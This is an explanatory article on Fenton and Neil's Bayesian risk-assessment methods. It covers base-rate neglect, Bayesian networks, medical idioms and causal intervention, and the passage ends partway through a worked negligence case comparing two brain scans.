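# Fenton and Neil's Bayesian risk-assessment methods in medicine and their use in other decisions

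## Bayes' theorem, Bayesian networks and the work of Fenton and Neil

Norman Fenton, emeritus professor of risk at Queen Mary University of London, and Martin Neil, professor of computer science and statistics there, have built probability models for some thirty years to support decisions that depend on uncertain evidence. They use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and Bayesian networks, which apply that rule to many linked uncertainties. With colleagues, mostly at Queen Mary, they have used these tools to compare the risks of medical tests and to predict complications in injured patients. They have also applied them to court evidence, product safety, the prediction of violence after release from prison, and the dispute over whether COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate the chance of reoffending, is racially biased.

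Predictions are easier to check in medicine than in criminal justice, because a hospital usually finds out eventually whether a patient had the disease. A court may never learn whether the defendant committed the crime, and official records of reoffending contain only the offences that the police learned about.

### From software to medicine

Both men worked on software before they turned to medicine. Fenton took a doctorate in mathematics at Sheffield in 1981 and moved into computing a few years later. According to his curriculum vitae at Queen Mary University of London, he became a reader in software reliability at City University in 1989 and a professor there in 1992, then moved to Queen Mary in 2000. Neil has a doctorate in statistics and software metrics (numerical measures of programs and of the work that goes into them). Before his academic career he held senior posts at the bank JP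 Morgan, where he worked on the governance of software projects, and at Lloyd's Register, where he worked on evaluating safety-critical systems.

Software safety is hard to assess with ordinary statistics. A system that shuts down a nuclear reactor should almost never fail, so there is no long run of failures to estimate a failure rate from. Those who license the system have other evidence, such as the quality of the specification, the reputation of the manufacturer and the commercial pressure on the project. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, by Fenton, Littlewood, Neil and colleagues, combines such evidence in a single network. The group built the model with experts who had assessed this kind of software for safety authorities. It covered only the early stages of development, up to the document that specifies the computer system,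 and the group described it as work in progress.

Fenton and Neil next worked on predicting software defects, where they explicitly criticised purely data-driven methods. In *Managing Risk in the Modern World*, Fenton and Neil (2007) describe a regression model, a formula fitted to past projects, that was supposed to predict how many defects testers would find. The model could not predict that a team that does no testing will find no defects, a fact obvious to anyone who knows what testing is, because the past data included too few such cases. Queen Mary University of London's *Causal Bayesian reasoning in critical decision making* traces their whole approach of combining data with expert knowledge in causal models to a 1999 paper on this problem.

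In 1998 Fenton and Neil founded the company Agena with a third colleague, and Fenton was its chief executive until 2015. Agena sells AgenaRisk, the program they and their co-workers use to run most of the models in their papers. Neil now calls the program agena.ai on his staff page at Queen Mary University of London. So the two have a commercial as well as an academic stake in the method, and they often recommend the program by name in their papers.

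The work moved into medicine around 2008. That year Fenton was an expert witness for the claimant in a negligence case against the National Health Service, and in the same period he led a research project on data and clinical decisions. Work with trauma surgeons at the Royal London Hospital followed, as Queen Mary University of London's *New software helps improve critical decision making* describes. Hospitals have far more data than reactor licensers do, but their records often lack the variable that matters, such as the true state of a patient whom nobody tested. A doctor's knowledge of how a disease works can partly fill that gap.

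### The Harvard question

*Comparing risks of alternative medical diagnosis using Bayesian arguments* (Fenton and Neil, 2010) begins with a question that researchers once put to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School. A heart disease affects one person in a thousand. A test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of people without the disease. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, what is the probability that they have the disease?

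Almost half of the 60 answered 95%, and the average answer was 56%. The correct answer is just under 2%.

Counting people is the easiest way to see why. Suppose 100,000 people take the test. At one in a thousand, 100 of them have the disease, and all 100 test positive. The other 99,900 are healthy, and 5% of them, which is 4,995 people, test positive as well. That makes 5,095 positive results, of which 100 are correct, and 100 divided by 5,095 is 1.96%. (The running text of the 2010 paper has 5,005 at this point; its diagram has the right figure.)

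People who answer 95% have confused the share of healthy people who test negative with the share of people testing positive who have the disease. They have also ignored the base rate, meaning how common the disease is in the group the person comes from, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. The positive result is still informative because it raises the probability of disease about twentyfold, but that probability was very small before the test and remains small after it.

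Bayes' theorem does the same calculation with probabilities in place of people. Write H for the claim (the person has the disease) and E for the evidence (the test is positive). P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of the claim before anyone takes the evidence into account, and P(H | E) is the posterior probability, the probability afterwards. The theorem is:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

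The top line is the share of all people who are ill and test positive. The bottom line adds the people who are healthy and test positive, so the fraction is the one that the counting produced. With the Harvard figures:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} = \frac{0.001}{0.05095} \approx 0.0196$$

The appendix of the 2010 paper misprints this result as 0.1963, which is ten times too large.

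### Measures of accuracy

The word "accurate" can refer to several quantities, and much of the argument over medical tests, and later over COMPAS, comes from people using it for different ones. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom a test or classifier (any rule or program that sorts people into categories) flags, which is 5% in the Harvard question. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom it misses, which is zero in that question. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is 1.96% there.

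The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the Harvard question, an ill person is certain to test positive and a healthy person has a 5% chance, so the ratio for a positive result is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. The likelihood ratio gives Bayes' theorem a shorter form, in which the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 20 to 999, which is again a probability of 1.96%.

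In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The same test then gives posterior odds of 20 to 9, or a positive predictive value of 69%. Positive predictive value therefore depends on the population as well as the test, so a figure from one hospital need not hold in another.

Many models give each person a probability instead of a yes or no, so they need other measures. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 20% probability of having a condition, about one in five of them has it. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, counting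 an outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Halving every probability a model produces ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Predicting 0.1% for everybody in the Harvard population gives perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks good, but the AUC is 0.5 and no doctor could use the prediction to decide whom to treat. A single score can therefore mislead, particularly when the outcome is rare.

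### What a Bayesian network is

The formula is enough for one test and one disease, but a second piece of evidence complicates the calculation. If the person in the Harvard question tests positive again, multiplying the odds by 20 a second time gives 400 to 999, or a probability of about 29%, but this is valid only if the errors of the two tests are independent. If a harmless substance in the blood caused the first false positive, it will probably cause another, and the second result adds little evidence. With a dozen symptoms, tests and risk factors, the calculation has to account for which ones depend on which.

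A Bayesian network is a diagram that does this. It consists of uncertain variables joined by arrows, without loops, and a probability table for each variable. *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development* (Kyrimi, Neves and colleagues, 2020), co-authored by Fenton and Neil, gives a three-variable example in which one arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer and another from lung cancer to the X-ray result. Smoking is then a "parent" of lung cancer, and lung cancer is a parent of the X-ray result.

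A variable's node probability table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Smoking has no parents, so its table is just a prior. In one set of tables that reproduces the published figures, 60% of patients smoke, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer, and the X-ray is positive for 95% of patients with cancer and 10% of patients without it. These numbers are for teaching and are not epidemiological estimates. Before anything is known about a patient, the probability of lung cancer is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%.

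Evidence can then update probabilities in either direction. Forward reasoning follows the arrows, from cause to effect. Once the doctor learns that the patient smokes, the probability of cancer rises from 6.4% to 10%. For the same example, *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) also reports that the probability of a positive X-ray rises from 15.4% to 18.5%. Backward reasoning runs against the arrows, from effect to cause. If the doctor knows only that the X-ray is positive, applying Bayes' theorem to the tables above raises the probability of cancer from 6.4% to about 39% and the probability that the patient smokes from 60% to about 72%.

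Each missing arrow in the network is also an assumption. No arrow runs directly from smoking to the X-ray, so the network assumes that smoking affects the film only through cancer. If smoking also leaves marks that a radiologist can mistake for a tumour, that assumption is false, and the network will understate the dependence between smoking and the film. Such assumptions greatly reduce the number of probabilities the modeller has to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million joint combinations, far too many to estimate one by one, while a sparse network needs only a small table for each variable.

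#### Explaining away

Simple formulas work badly when an effect has two possible causes. In the "Asia" network, a teaching example that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988 and that *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) reproduces, tuberculosis and lung cancer can each produce an abnormal X-ray. An abnormal X-ray therefore makes both diseases more probable. If a laboratory then confirms tuberculosis, the probability of cancer falls back towards its original value, even though the laboratory did not test for cancer, because tuberculosis explains away the abnormal X-ray.

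Fenton and Neil, in the 2007 report, work through an everyday case with themselves as the latecomers. A train strike has a probability of 10%, and Martin oversleeps with a probability of 40%. Norman is late with probability 0.8 if there is a strike and 0.1 if there is not. Martin is late with probability 0.8 if he oversleeps on a strike day, 0.6 if only one of the two happens, and 0.3 if neither does. Running Bayes' theorem through those tables gives:

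| Evidence | Train strike | Martin overslept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| Norman is late | 47% | 40% |
| Martin is late | 15% | 56% |
| Both are late | 59% | 51% |
| Martin is late and there is a strike | 100% | 47% |

With only Martin late, oversleeping is the most likely explanation. When Norman is late too, the strike becomes more likely than oversleeping. Norman's lateness alone (second row) does not change the probability that Martin overslept, because the two causes are independent until someone observes their common effect, Martin's lateness. After that, evidence about one cause is also evidence about the other. Explaining away is a matter of degree. Even when the strike is certain (last row), the probability of oversleeping is 47%, above its prior of 40%, because a strike would not guarantee that Martin was late.

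Doing this arithmetic by hand is tedious for four variables and infeasible for forty, so the idea had few practical uses before the late 1980s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and, separately, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter then published algorithms that do the updating efficiently for a large class of networks. The Danish company Hugin released the first commercial program in 1992. No known algorithm is efficient for every network, but real models with several hundred variables are often sparse enough for these methods to work.

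### Observing and intervening

Everything so far concerns observation, in which somebody learns a fact and revises the other probabilities. A decision is different because it changes something. Kyrimi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thermometer in their paper on medical idioms. Fever causes a high reading, so a high reading is evidence of fever. But if the patient rubs the thermometer until it shows the same temperature, the reading is no evidence of fever.

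Pearl's notation distinguishes the two cases. P(fever | reading = high) is the probability of fever given that somebody *sees* a high reading, and P(fever | do(reading = high)) is the probability given that somebody *makes* the reading high. To calculate the "do" version, the modeller deletes every arrow pointing into the variable that was set, which is called graph surgery, and then updates as usual. With the arrow from fever to thermometer deleted, a high reading produced by rubbing the thermometer correctly leaves the probability of fever at its prior.

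Graph surgery works only if the arrows represent real causes, but inference from observations doesn't require this. A modeller could draw the arrow from thermometer to fever, recalculate the tables to match, and get the same answer to any question about what an observed reading implies. However, the reversed network has no arrow into the thermometer to cut, so it would treat rubbing the thermometer as a cause of fever. Fenton and Neil remark in the 2010 paper that experts often disagree about the direction of an arrow and that the rival models may still produce exactly the same results. That is right for diagnosis, but it is not safe to rely on when predicting what a treatment or policy would do.

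Observing and intervening can also give different probabilities when the arrow points from cause to effect. In the three-variable network no arrow points into smoking, so there is none to cut, and the probability of cancer is 10% whether the patient is observed to smoke or made to smoke. Suppose instead that some patients work in a trade where most people smoke and the dust also causes lung cancer. Smokers would then have more cancer partly because of their jobs. Observing that a patient smokes would raise the probability of cancer more than making the patient smoke would, and persuading the patient to stop would help less than a comparison of smokers with non-smokers suggests.

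Kyrimi and colleagues examined 123 papers from 2012 to 2018 on Bayesian networks in healthcare for their scoping review, and found that the vast majority used the networks only for reasoning from observation.

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to a particular person in different circumstances. For example, would a smoker with lung cancer have developed it if they had never smoked? Answering such a question combines observation with intervention. The modeller makes two copies of the network that share their background variables. In the copy for the actual world, the modeller enters the facts about the patient, including the cancer, as evidence to update background variables such as exposure or susceptibility. In the copy for the imagined world, the modeller cuts the arrows into smoking, sets it to "no" and reads off the new probability of cancer. A judge deciding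 whether smoking caused this patient's cancer needs the counterfactual, while a doctor advising a healthy smoker to quit needs only the intervention.

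## How the networks are constructed

To build a Bayesian network, a modeller chooses the direction of the arrows and then fills in the node probability tables. Kyrimi and colleagues complain that most published medical networks come with no explanation of how the modellers chose the arrows or why a doctor should believe them. They propose assembling networks from idioms, small reusable patterns that each represent one common type of reasoning. Neil, Fenton and Nielsen introduced this method in 2000 for networks of any kind, and Kyrimi and colleagues adapted it to medicine.

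### The four general idioms

The cause-consequence idiom is an arrow from an event to its effect, for example from a car accident to a head injury. The arrow follows the order of time, because an effect cannot come before its cause.

In the measurement idiom, two arrows point into a recorded value, one from the true value and one from the accuracy of the measurement. For example, when a doctor uses a chest X-ray to check for internal bleeding, the patient is bleeding or not before anyone takes the X-ray. The arrow therefore runs from the bleeding to the X-ray result, even though the doctor reasons from the result to the bleeding.

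The definition/synthesis idiom combines several variables into one. Sometimes this is a matter of definition, as when height and weight determine a person's body mass index. In other cases the modeller invents a summary variable to keep the tables small. If six yes-or-no factors affect one yes-or-no outcome, the outcome's table has 64 combinations, each of which needs a probability. If the modeller groups the factors into two yes-or-no summaries of three factors each, the tables have 8, 8 and 4 combinations, or 20 in all. However, the network can then no longer distinguish two patients whose summaries match, even if their underlying factors differ.

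The induction idiom is used to learn about a population from some of its members and apply the result to a new member. Neil, Tailor and colleagues (2007), in *Modelling dependable systems using hybrid Bayesian networks*, give the example of an untested 2-litre engine, where the only records are for 3, 1.6 and 1-litre engines from the same family. The modeller uses the test results to update beliefs about the family's failure rates, then uses those beliefs to derive a probability distribution for the new engine. The reliability of this prediction depends on whether the new engine really belongs with the others. A doctor makes the same assumption when applying a success rate from past patients to the next one.

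### An X-ray with numbers

Kyrimi and colleagues assign a standard X-ray a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5%. If 10% of the patients X-rayed are bleeding internally, then out of 1,000 patients, 100 are bleeding and the X-ray detects 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. So 95 of the 104 positive results (91%) are correct, and 5 of the 896 patients with negative results (0.6%) are bleeding.

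If the film is blurred, the false positive rate might instead be 10% and the false negative rate 30% (these figures, like the 10% prior, are illustrative). Among 1,000 patients, there would then be 70 correct positives and 90 false ones, so only 44% of patients with a positive result would be bleeding.

The doctor may not know how good the film is, so the accuracy variable has its own prior. With an 80% probability that the film is standard and 20% that it is poor, the network gives the third row below.

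| Accuracy of the film | Bleeding, after a positive result | Bleeding, after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91% | 0.6% |
| Poor | 44% | 3.6% |
| Uncertain (80% standard, 20% poor) | 78% | 1.1% |

A positive result also raises the probability that the film is poor, from 20% to 28%, because poor films give more positives in this population. If a surgeon then finds no bleeding, that probability rises to 71%.

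Accuracy matters even more when several results depend on the same person or machine. Suppose two films of the same patient are both positive. If each film independently has a 20% chance of being poor, the probability that the patient is not bleeding falls to 0.9%. If the same machine took both, so that they are either both standard or both poor, the probability is 2.2%. Kyrimi and colleagues recommend a shared reliability variable for this reason. A patient who exaggerates one symptom may exaggerate others, and a clinician who has already settled on a diagnosis may misread more than one sign.

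The same pattern works outside medicine. Fenton and Neil (2004), in *Combining evidence in risk analysis using Bayesian Networks*, model a component that the operator of a safety-critical system buys from a supplier. For a component from a very good supplier that will see heavy use, the model gives a 70% probability of no failures in ten years. If the best possible testing finds no faults, the probability rises above the operator's 95% threshold. If the user then enters that the testing was very poor, the probability drops back to roughly 70%, and the operator should reject the component.

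### The medical idioms

The general idioms leave many choices open, so Kyrimi and colleagues first sort variables by their role in a doctor's reasoning. Their running example is coronary artery disease.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The state of health in question | Coronary artery disease |
| Manifestation | A symptom, sign or test result that the condition produces | Chest pain |
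| Risk factor | An observable trait or exposure that makes the condition more likely | Obesity, diabetes, family history |
| Pathogenic mechanism | The hidden process by which the condition develops | Plaque building up in the arteries |
| Treatment | What clinicians do about the condition | Medication |
| Comorbidity | Another condition in the same patient | Lung cancer |
| Complication | A later harm from the condition or its treatment | Heart attack |

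A variable's class depends on the clinic. For example, obesity is a risk factor to a heart specialist but the condition itself in an obesity clinic. The modeller then uses a flowchart to choose one of ten medical idioms based on the classes. Most of these are special cases of the general idioms. For instance, a manifestation is a measurement of the condition.

In the heart example, arrows run from obesity and diabetes to plaque in the arteries, and from plaque to heart disease. Heart disease causes the patient's symptoms and may lead to a heart attack. Lung cancer can also cause chest pain, so a diagnosis of lung cancer partly accounts for the pain and makes it weaker evidence of heart disease. Quick Medical Reference, an older diagnostic network, treated diseases as independent, although some are known to occur together.

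Kyrimi and colleagues combine these idioms in a simplified diagnostic network for the disease. Some of the ten idioms do not appear in it, and others can appear more than once. The idioms also overlap; for example, the risk factor idiom is part of the mechanism idiom, because obesity is a risk factor that acts through the arteries.

#### Treatment

The treatment idiom needs the most care, because sicker patients are more likely to get the treatment. Suppose that 30% of a clinic's patients have coronary artery disease, and that doctors prescribe a drug to 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. Suppose also that the drug halves the risk of a heart attack, from 20% to 10% in patients with the disease and from 2% to 1% in the others. The clinic's records would show heart attacks in 8.0% of patients who took the drug and 3.6% of those who did not, so the drug would wrongly appear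 to more than double the risk.

The correct comparison averages over the whole clinic, whoever got the drug. Write *t* for the treatment, *c* for the presence or absence of the disease, and *m* for a heart attack:

$$P(m \mid do(t)) = \sum_c P(m \mid t, c)\,P(c)$$

The risk of heart attack is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7% if everybody gets the drug, and 7.4% if nobody does. The formula works here because the disease is the only common cause of treatment and heart attack, and the clinic recorded it. If doctors also prescribe according to an impression of frailty that they never write down, the drug's effect cannot be calculated from the records. A randomised trial can still measure it, because chance decides who gets the drug.

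Another idiom covers counterfactual questions about treatment, such as whether a patient would have avoided a heart attack on a different drug. Pearl's method cuts the arrows into the treatment only in the imagined world. Kyrimi and colleagues also cut them in the actual world, which can lose information. If nobody recorded whether the patient had the disease, the doctor's decision to prescribe is a clue that they did, but a network without the arrow from disease to treatment cannot use it.

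Kyrimi and colleagues checked the idioms against two models, one for predicting clotting failure after injury and a causal redrawing of a network for head injuries, and found them consistent with both. But members of the same group had built the first model and redrawn the second, and the idioms were partly based on the group's past models, so the agreement is weak evidence that other modellers would reach the same structures. The claim that idioms help clinicians follow and review a network also comes from the group's own project experience, with no comparison against people working without idioms.

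### Where the probabilities come from

Some of the tables can come from data. If a hospital has records of thousands of patients with and without a disease, the modeller can fill in a symptom's table with the share of each group that had the symptom. Published studies supply other numbers, particularly the error rates of tests and the base rates of diseases. The modeller asks experts for the rest. This is easy for a variable without parents. For example, an engineer who believes that 30% of suppliers are of high quality enters 0.3.

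Probabilities are harder to specify for variables with several parents. If three parents and their child each have five levels, from "very low" to "very high", the child's table has 125 combinations of parent levels with five probabilities for each, and no expert will give 625 sensible answers. In a 2004 article, Fenton and Neil suggest defining the table with a single expression, such as a weighted sum of the parents. The expert then gives about four numbers, which set how much each parent matters and how widely the child varies around the weighted sum.

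A weighted sum adds up influences, so it cannot represent a case where one parent cancels the effect of another. For example, whether a patient takes medicine properly makes no difference if nobody prescribed any. In such cases the modeller needs a different formula or the full table.

Experts can also give a whole distribution. Neil and colleagues ask for a triangular one, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values, because engineers find that easier than the standard statistical families. In one illustration, the prior peaks at 10 failures and falls to zero at 100. Bayes' theorem then updates the prior with data, so the expert's opinion has a large influence when there are few observations and less as they accumulate.

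Building the networks is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models for some of the work. *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* describes a web service that looks up medical knowledge and suggests parts of a network from a unified set of medical idioms. Four clinicians tried it, which is too few to show whether the resulting networks are any better.

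### Continuous quantities

Blood pressure and failure rates can take any value in a range, but a node probability table needs a finite list of states. Dividing the range into fixed intervals beforehand works badly because the modeller does not know where the evidence will put the probability. For example, if a failure rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 per hour, 100 equal intervals are each 0.01 wide. A machine that failed five times in 2,000 hours has a rate of about 0.0025, so almost the whole distribution falls inside the first interval, and the network cannot distinguish between the rates within it.

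Dynamic discretisation chooses the intervals during the calculation. Neil and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Start with a few coarse intervals for each continuous variable.
2. Calculate the probability tables for those intervals.
3. Enter the evidence and update the whole network.
4. Estimate how much error each interval introduces.
5. Split the intervals with the largest error and go back to step 2, until the error is acceptably small.

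The measure of error is relative entropy. If *f* is the true distribution and *g* is its approximation by flat steps, it is

$$D(f \,\|\, g) = \int f(x)\,\log\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,dx$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge. The factor *f*(*x*) means that errors count most where the probability is high. New evidence moves the probability elsewhere, and the program then draws new intervals there.

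The idea came from Kozlov and Koller, in *Nonuniform Dynamic Discretization in Hybrid Networks* (1997), whose uneven intervals were about four times as precise as the same number of even ones. Neil and colleagues fitted it into the standard updating algorithm and put it into AgenaRisk. They tested it on the machine with five failures in 2,000 hours, where an exact answer exists. After 50 rounds, the program gave a mean failure rate of 0.00249 per hour against an exact 0.0025. It also gave a probability of 0.244 that the average time between failures exceeds 600 hours, which is within 0.001 of the exact value. (The paper calls this the probability of surviving 600 hours. The chance that the machine actually runs for the next 600 hours without failing is slightly higher, about 27%.)

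Dynamic discretisation is more useful where no exact formula exists. For a system of two untested parts, Neil and colleagues combined expert priors with test records from three similar parts for each, and calculated a 35% probability that both parts meet the 600-hour requirement. The usual method is to draw tens of thousands of random samples. They present dynamic discretisation as an alternative but did not run both methods on this problem, so the evidence for its accuracy there is indirect.

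### Why data alone are not enough

Experts are needed because a program cannot learn the whole network from records alone. Lin's (2014) thesis, *Performing Bayesian Risk Aggregation using Discrete Approximation Algorithms with Graph Factorization*, which Neil and Fenton supervised, gives an example from finance. Share prices tend to fall when the market expects larger price swings. Analysts know that the fall causes the expectation, but a program could not learn this from the correlation, which would be the same if the expectation caused the fall.

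Medical records have the same limitation. In 1999 Sakellaropoulos and Nikiforidis published a network for head injuries that a program had learned purely from data. In this network, the brain scan result was a cause of the patient's outcome, and a delay in reaching hospital was a consequence of that outcome. The associations were real, and the network may have predicted outcomes well enough. But anyone who used it to plan care would conclude that getting patients to hospital faster does not help them.

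#### Lawnmowers and terrorists

Fenton and Neil made the argument publicly in a dispute with the Royal Statistical Society. In December 2017 the Society named 69, the average number of Americans who die in lawnmower accidents each year, its first international statistic of the year. The comparable average for Americans killed by immigrant jihadist terrorists was two. Kim Kardashian had tweeted the figures in response to President Trump's proposed migrant ban. According to the BBC's *Kim Kardashian's tweet on lawnmower deaths is awarded stat of the year* (2017), one judge praised the statistic for "its insight into risk".

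Fenton and Neil (2018), in *Are lawnmowers a greater risk than terrorists?*, replied that the comparison is misleading. Building on a criticism by the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, they pointed out that lawnmower deaths are nearly independent of each other. If lawnmowers kill an average of 69 people a year in independent accidents, the yearly toll will usually fall within about 17 of that average, and a doubling is practically impossible. Terrorist deaths have common causes, since one cell can kill many people in an attack and attack more than once. The distribution of yearly terrorist deaths therefore has a long tail, with a small but real probability of thousands of deaths in a year.

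The figures also left out the roughly 3,000 deaths of 11 September 2001. Averaged over 1970 to 2016, those deaths come to about 64 a year, nearly the same number as lawnmowers cause. So the choice of period alone can change the comparison by a factor of thirty.

A longer record would fix that problem, but not the others Fenton and Neil raise. Someone who never uses a lawnmower has almost no risk from one, and people in big cities face more risk from terrorists than people in the countryside, so a national average describes few individuals. More importantly, the terrorist deaths occurred while extensive security measures were in place. Predicting what would happen without those measures means reasoning about an intervention, and a count of past deaths alone is not enough for that.

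The Society's magazine, *Significance*, printed the argument in *Lawnmowers versus terrorists* (Fenton, Neil and Thieme, 2018), with a reply by Nick Thieme defending the award. According to the blog post *RSS Statistic of the year* (2018), Thieme called the number a descriptive statistic about the past, and "a good anchor" for judging the high number of gun deaths against the few killings by immigrant jihadists. This is a fair defence of the number, but the Society's citation claimed more, because it said that the figures highlight "misunderstandings of risk", and risk concerns the future.

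Our World in Data's *Is it fair to compare terrorism and disaster with other causes* (2018) found valid arguments on both sides. Even in 2001 terrorism caused only one in 770 American deaths, and it would have to kill more than 30,000 people in a year to account for 1% of them. So people who rank terrorism among the main threats to their lives are mistaken, as the Society wanted to show. But future tolls could be higher than past ones, and low tolls may partly reflect efforts to prevent attacks.

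I think Fenton and Neil are right about what the statistic leaves out, but their alternative is a causal diagram without numbers. They assert that deaths would rise drastically without security measures but do not estimate by how much, and their paper does not show whether a migrant ban would prevent any deaths. A modeller who knows the causes can identify which quantities are missing, but somebody still has to estimate them.

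### Disagreement, wrong numbers and rival networks

When experts supply what the data lack, the network inherits their faults, including their disagreements. Modellers can use a formal procedure to address disagreement. Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Network Decision Support Tool for Low Back Pain*, proposed the RAND appropriateness method for a network of clinicians' reasoning about back pain. In this method, panel members rate options privately, discuss the results and rate them again. The panel can still agree on something false. Where disagreement remains, the modeller can build each expert's version and see whether the versions lead to different decisions. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* (2025) proposes that modellers state a network's purpose and who had input into its design, so that outsiders know whose opinions it contains.

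A more serious worry is that elicited numbers may be wrong, since almost half the respondents to the Harvard question gave an answer that was far too high. Their mistake, however, was in combining numbers they had been given. With a network, people supply the inputs, such as how often a disease causes a symptom, and the program combines them. That removes one source of error, but the inputs can still be wrong.

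The usual way to check a network's probabilities is to vary them. In the X-ray example, suppose that a surgeon operates when the probability of bleeding exceeds 50%. After a positive standard film, a prior of 5% gives 83% and a prior of 20% gives 96%, so the surgeon operates either way. After a positive poor film, the same priors give 27% and 64%, so the decision depends on which prior is right. A rough prior can therefore be good enough when the evidence is strong. Fenton and Neil used this check in the negligence case of their 2010 paper, where the conclusion held even with the opposing side's figures. The check covers only the numbers somebody thinks to vary, and it does not test whether the arrows are right.

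The last objection is that networks with different arrows can fit the same data. In a chain of three variables, A causes B and B causes C. In a fork, B causes both A and C. In both, A and C are related until somebody learns B, and unrelated afterwards. Any table of observations that fits the chain therefore fits the fork equally well, and more data will not help to distinguish them. Only the collider, where A and C both cause B, can be distinguished from the other two, because A and C are unrelated until somebody learns B, and related afterwards.

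As with the thermometer, the choice between the chain and the fork matters only when somebody intervenes, because changing A affects C in the chain but not in the fork. To choose, the modeller needs an experiment or outside knowledge, such as which event came first. The idioms encode this kind of knowledge, which is usually uncontroversial for a disease and its test but much less secure when two long-standing conditions, such as depression and chronic pain, could each have caused the other.

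## Case report: comparing two diagnostic tests in a negligence claim

In 2008, Fenton worked on a negligence case that depended on a choice between two brain scans. The claimant, a diabetic woman, had a stroke after the more invasive scan. Fenton and Neil helped her lawyers compare the risks of the two scans and published the comparison in their 2010 paper. The case involves so few variables that a reader can check every figure by hand.

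Fenton and Neil do not name the case, but its facts match those in Cranston's (2008) High Court judgment in *Birch v University College London Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, which followed a trial in July 2008. Fenton's curriculum vitae at Queen Mary University of London also dates his work on the negligence case to July and August of that year. If it is the same case, the judgment gives the opposing evidence and the reasons for the verdict, most of which the paper omits.

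### The patient and the two scans

Janet Birch, a 55-year-old who had had insulin-dependent diabetes for twenty years, went into Watford General Hospital in June 2003 with a bad headache and vomiting. She had a palsy of the right third nerve, which lifts the eyelid and moves most of the muscles of the eye. Her pupil still worked normally, which was reassuring because the fibres that control the pupil run along the outside of the nerve (Alhamami, 2026, *Modern management of third nerve palsy*). A swollen artery presses on those fibres first, whereas diabetes damages the core of the nerve. Diabetic patients with a "pupil-sparing" palsy usually recover within weeks without treatment, and Birch had already recovered from two similar episodes.

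Two rarer causes could have been fatal. One was an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. The other was cavernous sinus pathology, meaning a tumour, clot or infection in one of the spaces in the skull through which the nerve passes. The neurologist who saw Birch on a Friday thought both unlikely but wanted an urgent magnetic resonance angiography (MRA) scan, which maps blood vessels from outside the body and can detect either condition. Watford could not arrange one before Monday, so it sent her that night to a specialist hospital at Queen Square in London.

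The neurology ward there had no free bed, so Birch went to the neurosurgeons. They chose a catheter angiogram, in which a doctor threads a tube from the groin up through the arteries and injects dye. This test is better at finding aneurysms, but it cannot detect cavernous sinus pathology and it can dislodge a clot that travels to the brain. On Saturday it found no aneurysm, and Birch's palsy turned out to be the harmless kind. That afternoon she had a stroke that left her weak down her left side.

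### One million similar patients

Both sides had statistics about the tests, but according to Fenton and Neil neither could combine them into a direct comparison. A surgeon advising the claimant used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the patient had an aneurysm even though an MRA had found none. He argued that this probability was far below the 1% risk of stroke from the catheter.

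On the claimant's figures, the probability of a missed aneurysm is about 0.05%, and the surgeon was right. On the defence's figures it is nearly 5%, and his argument appears to fail. Both results assume that MRA never reports an aneurysm that is not there. Since few aneurysms burst in any one weekend, the comparison must also include the chance that a missed aneurysm leads to death. It must also include cavernous sinus pathology, which the surgeon left out.

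Fenton and Neil added both and replaced the formula with an event tree for each test. An event tree starts with a group of people and divides it at each uncertain step. Theirs start with a million patients like Birch, of whom 1% have an aneurysm, 1% have cavernous sinus pathology and 98% have the harmless palsy. Of the aneurysms, 99% are large and 1% are small.

MRA detects 95% of large aneurysms, 50% of small ones and 90% of cavernous sinus cases. The catheter test detects 99% of large aneurysms, 90% of small ones and no cavernous sinus cases. An aneurysm that the test misses has a 2% chance of bursting and killing the patient within 48 hours. Cavernous sinus pathology kills 20% of patients if the test finds it and 50% if the test misses it. The catheter test also causes a permanent stroke in 1% of the patients who survive, while MRA causes none.

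Each number at the end of a tree is the starting number multiplied by the percentages along its branch. For example, the number of deaths from large aneurysms after an MRA is 1,000,000 × 1% × 99% × 5% × 2%, or about 10.

| Cause of the palsy | Patients | Deaths by the MRA route | Deaths by the catheter route | Strokes by the catheter route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large aneurysm | 9,900 | 10 | 2 | 99 |
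| Small aneurysm | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cavernous sinus pathology | 10,000 | 2,300 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Harmless palsy | 980,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,800 |
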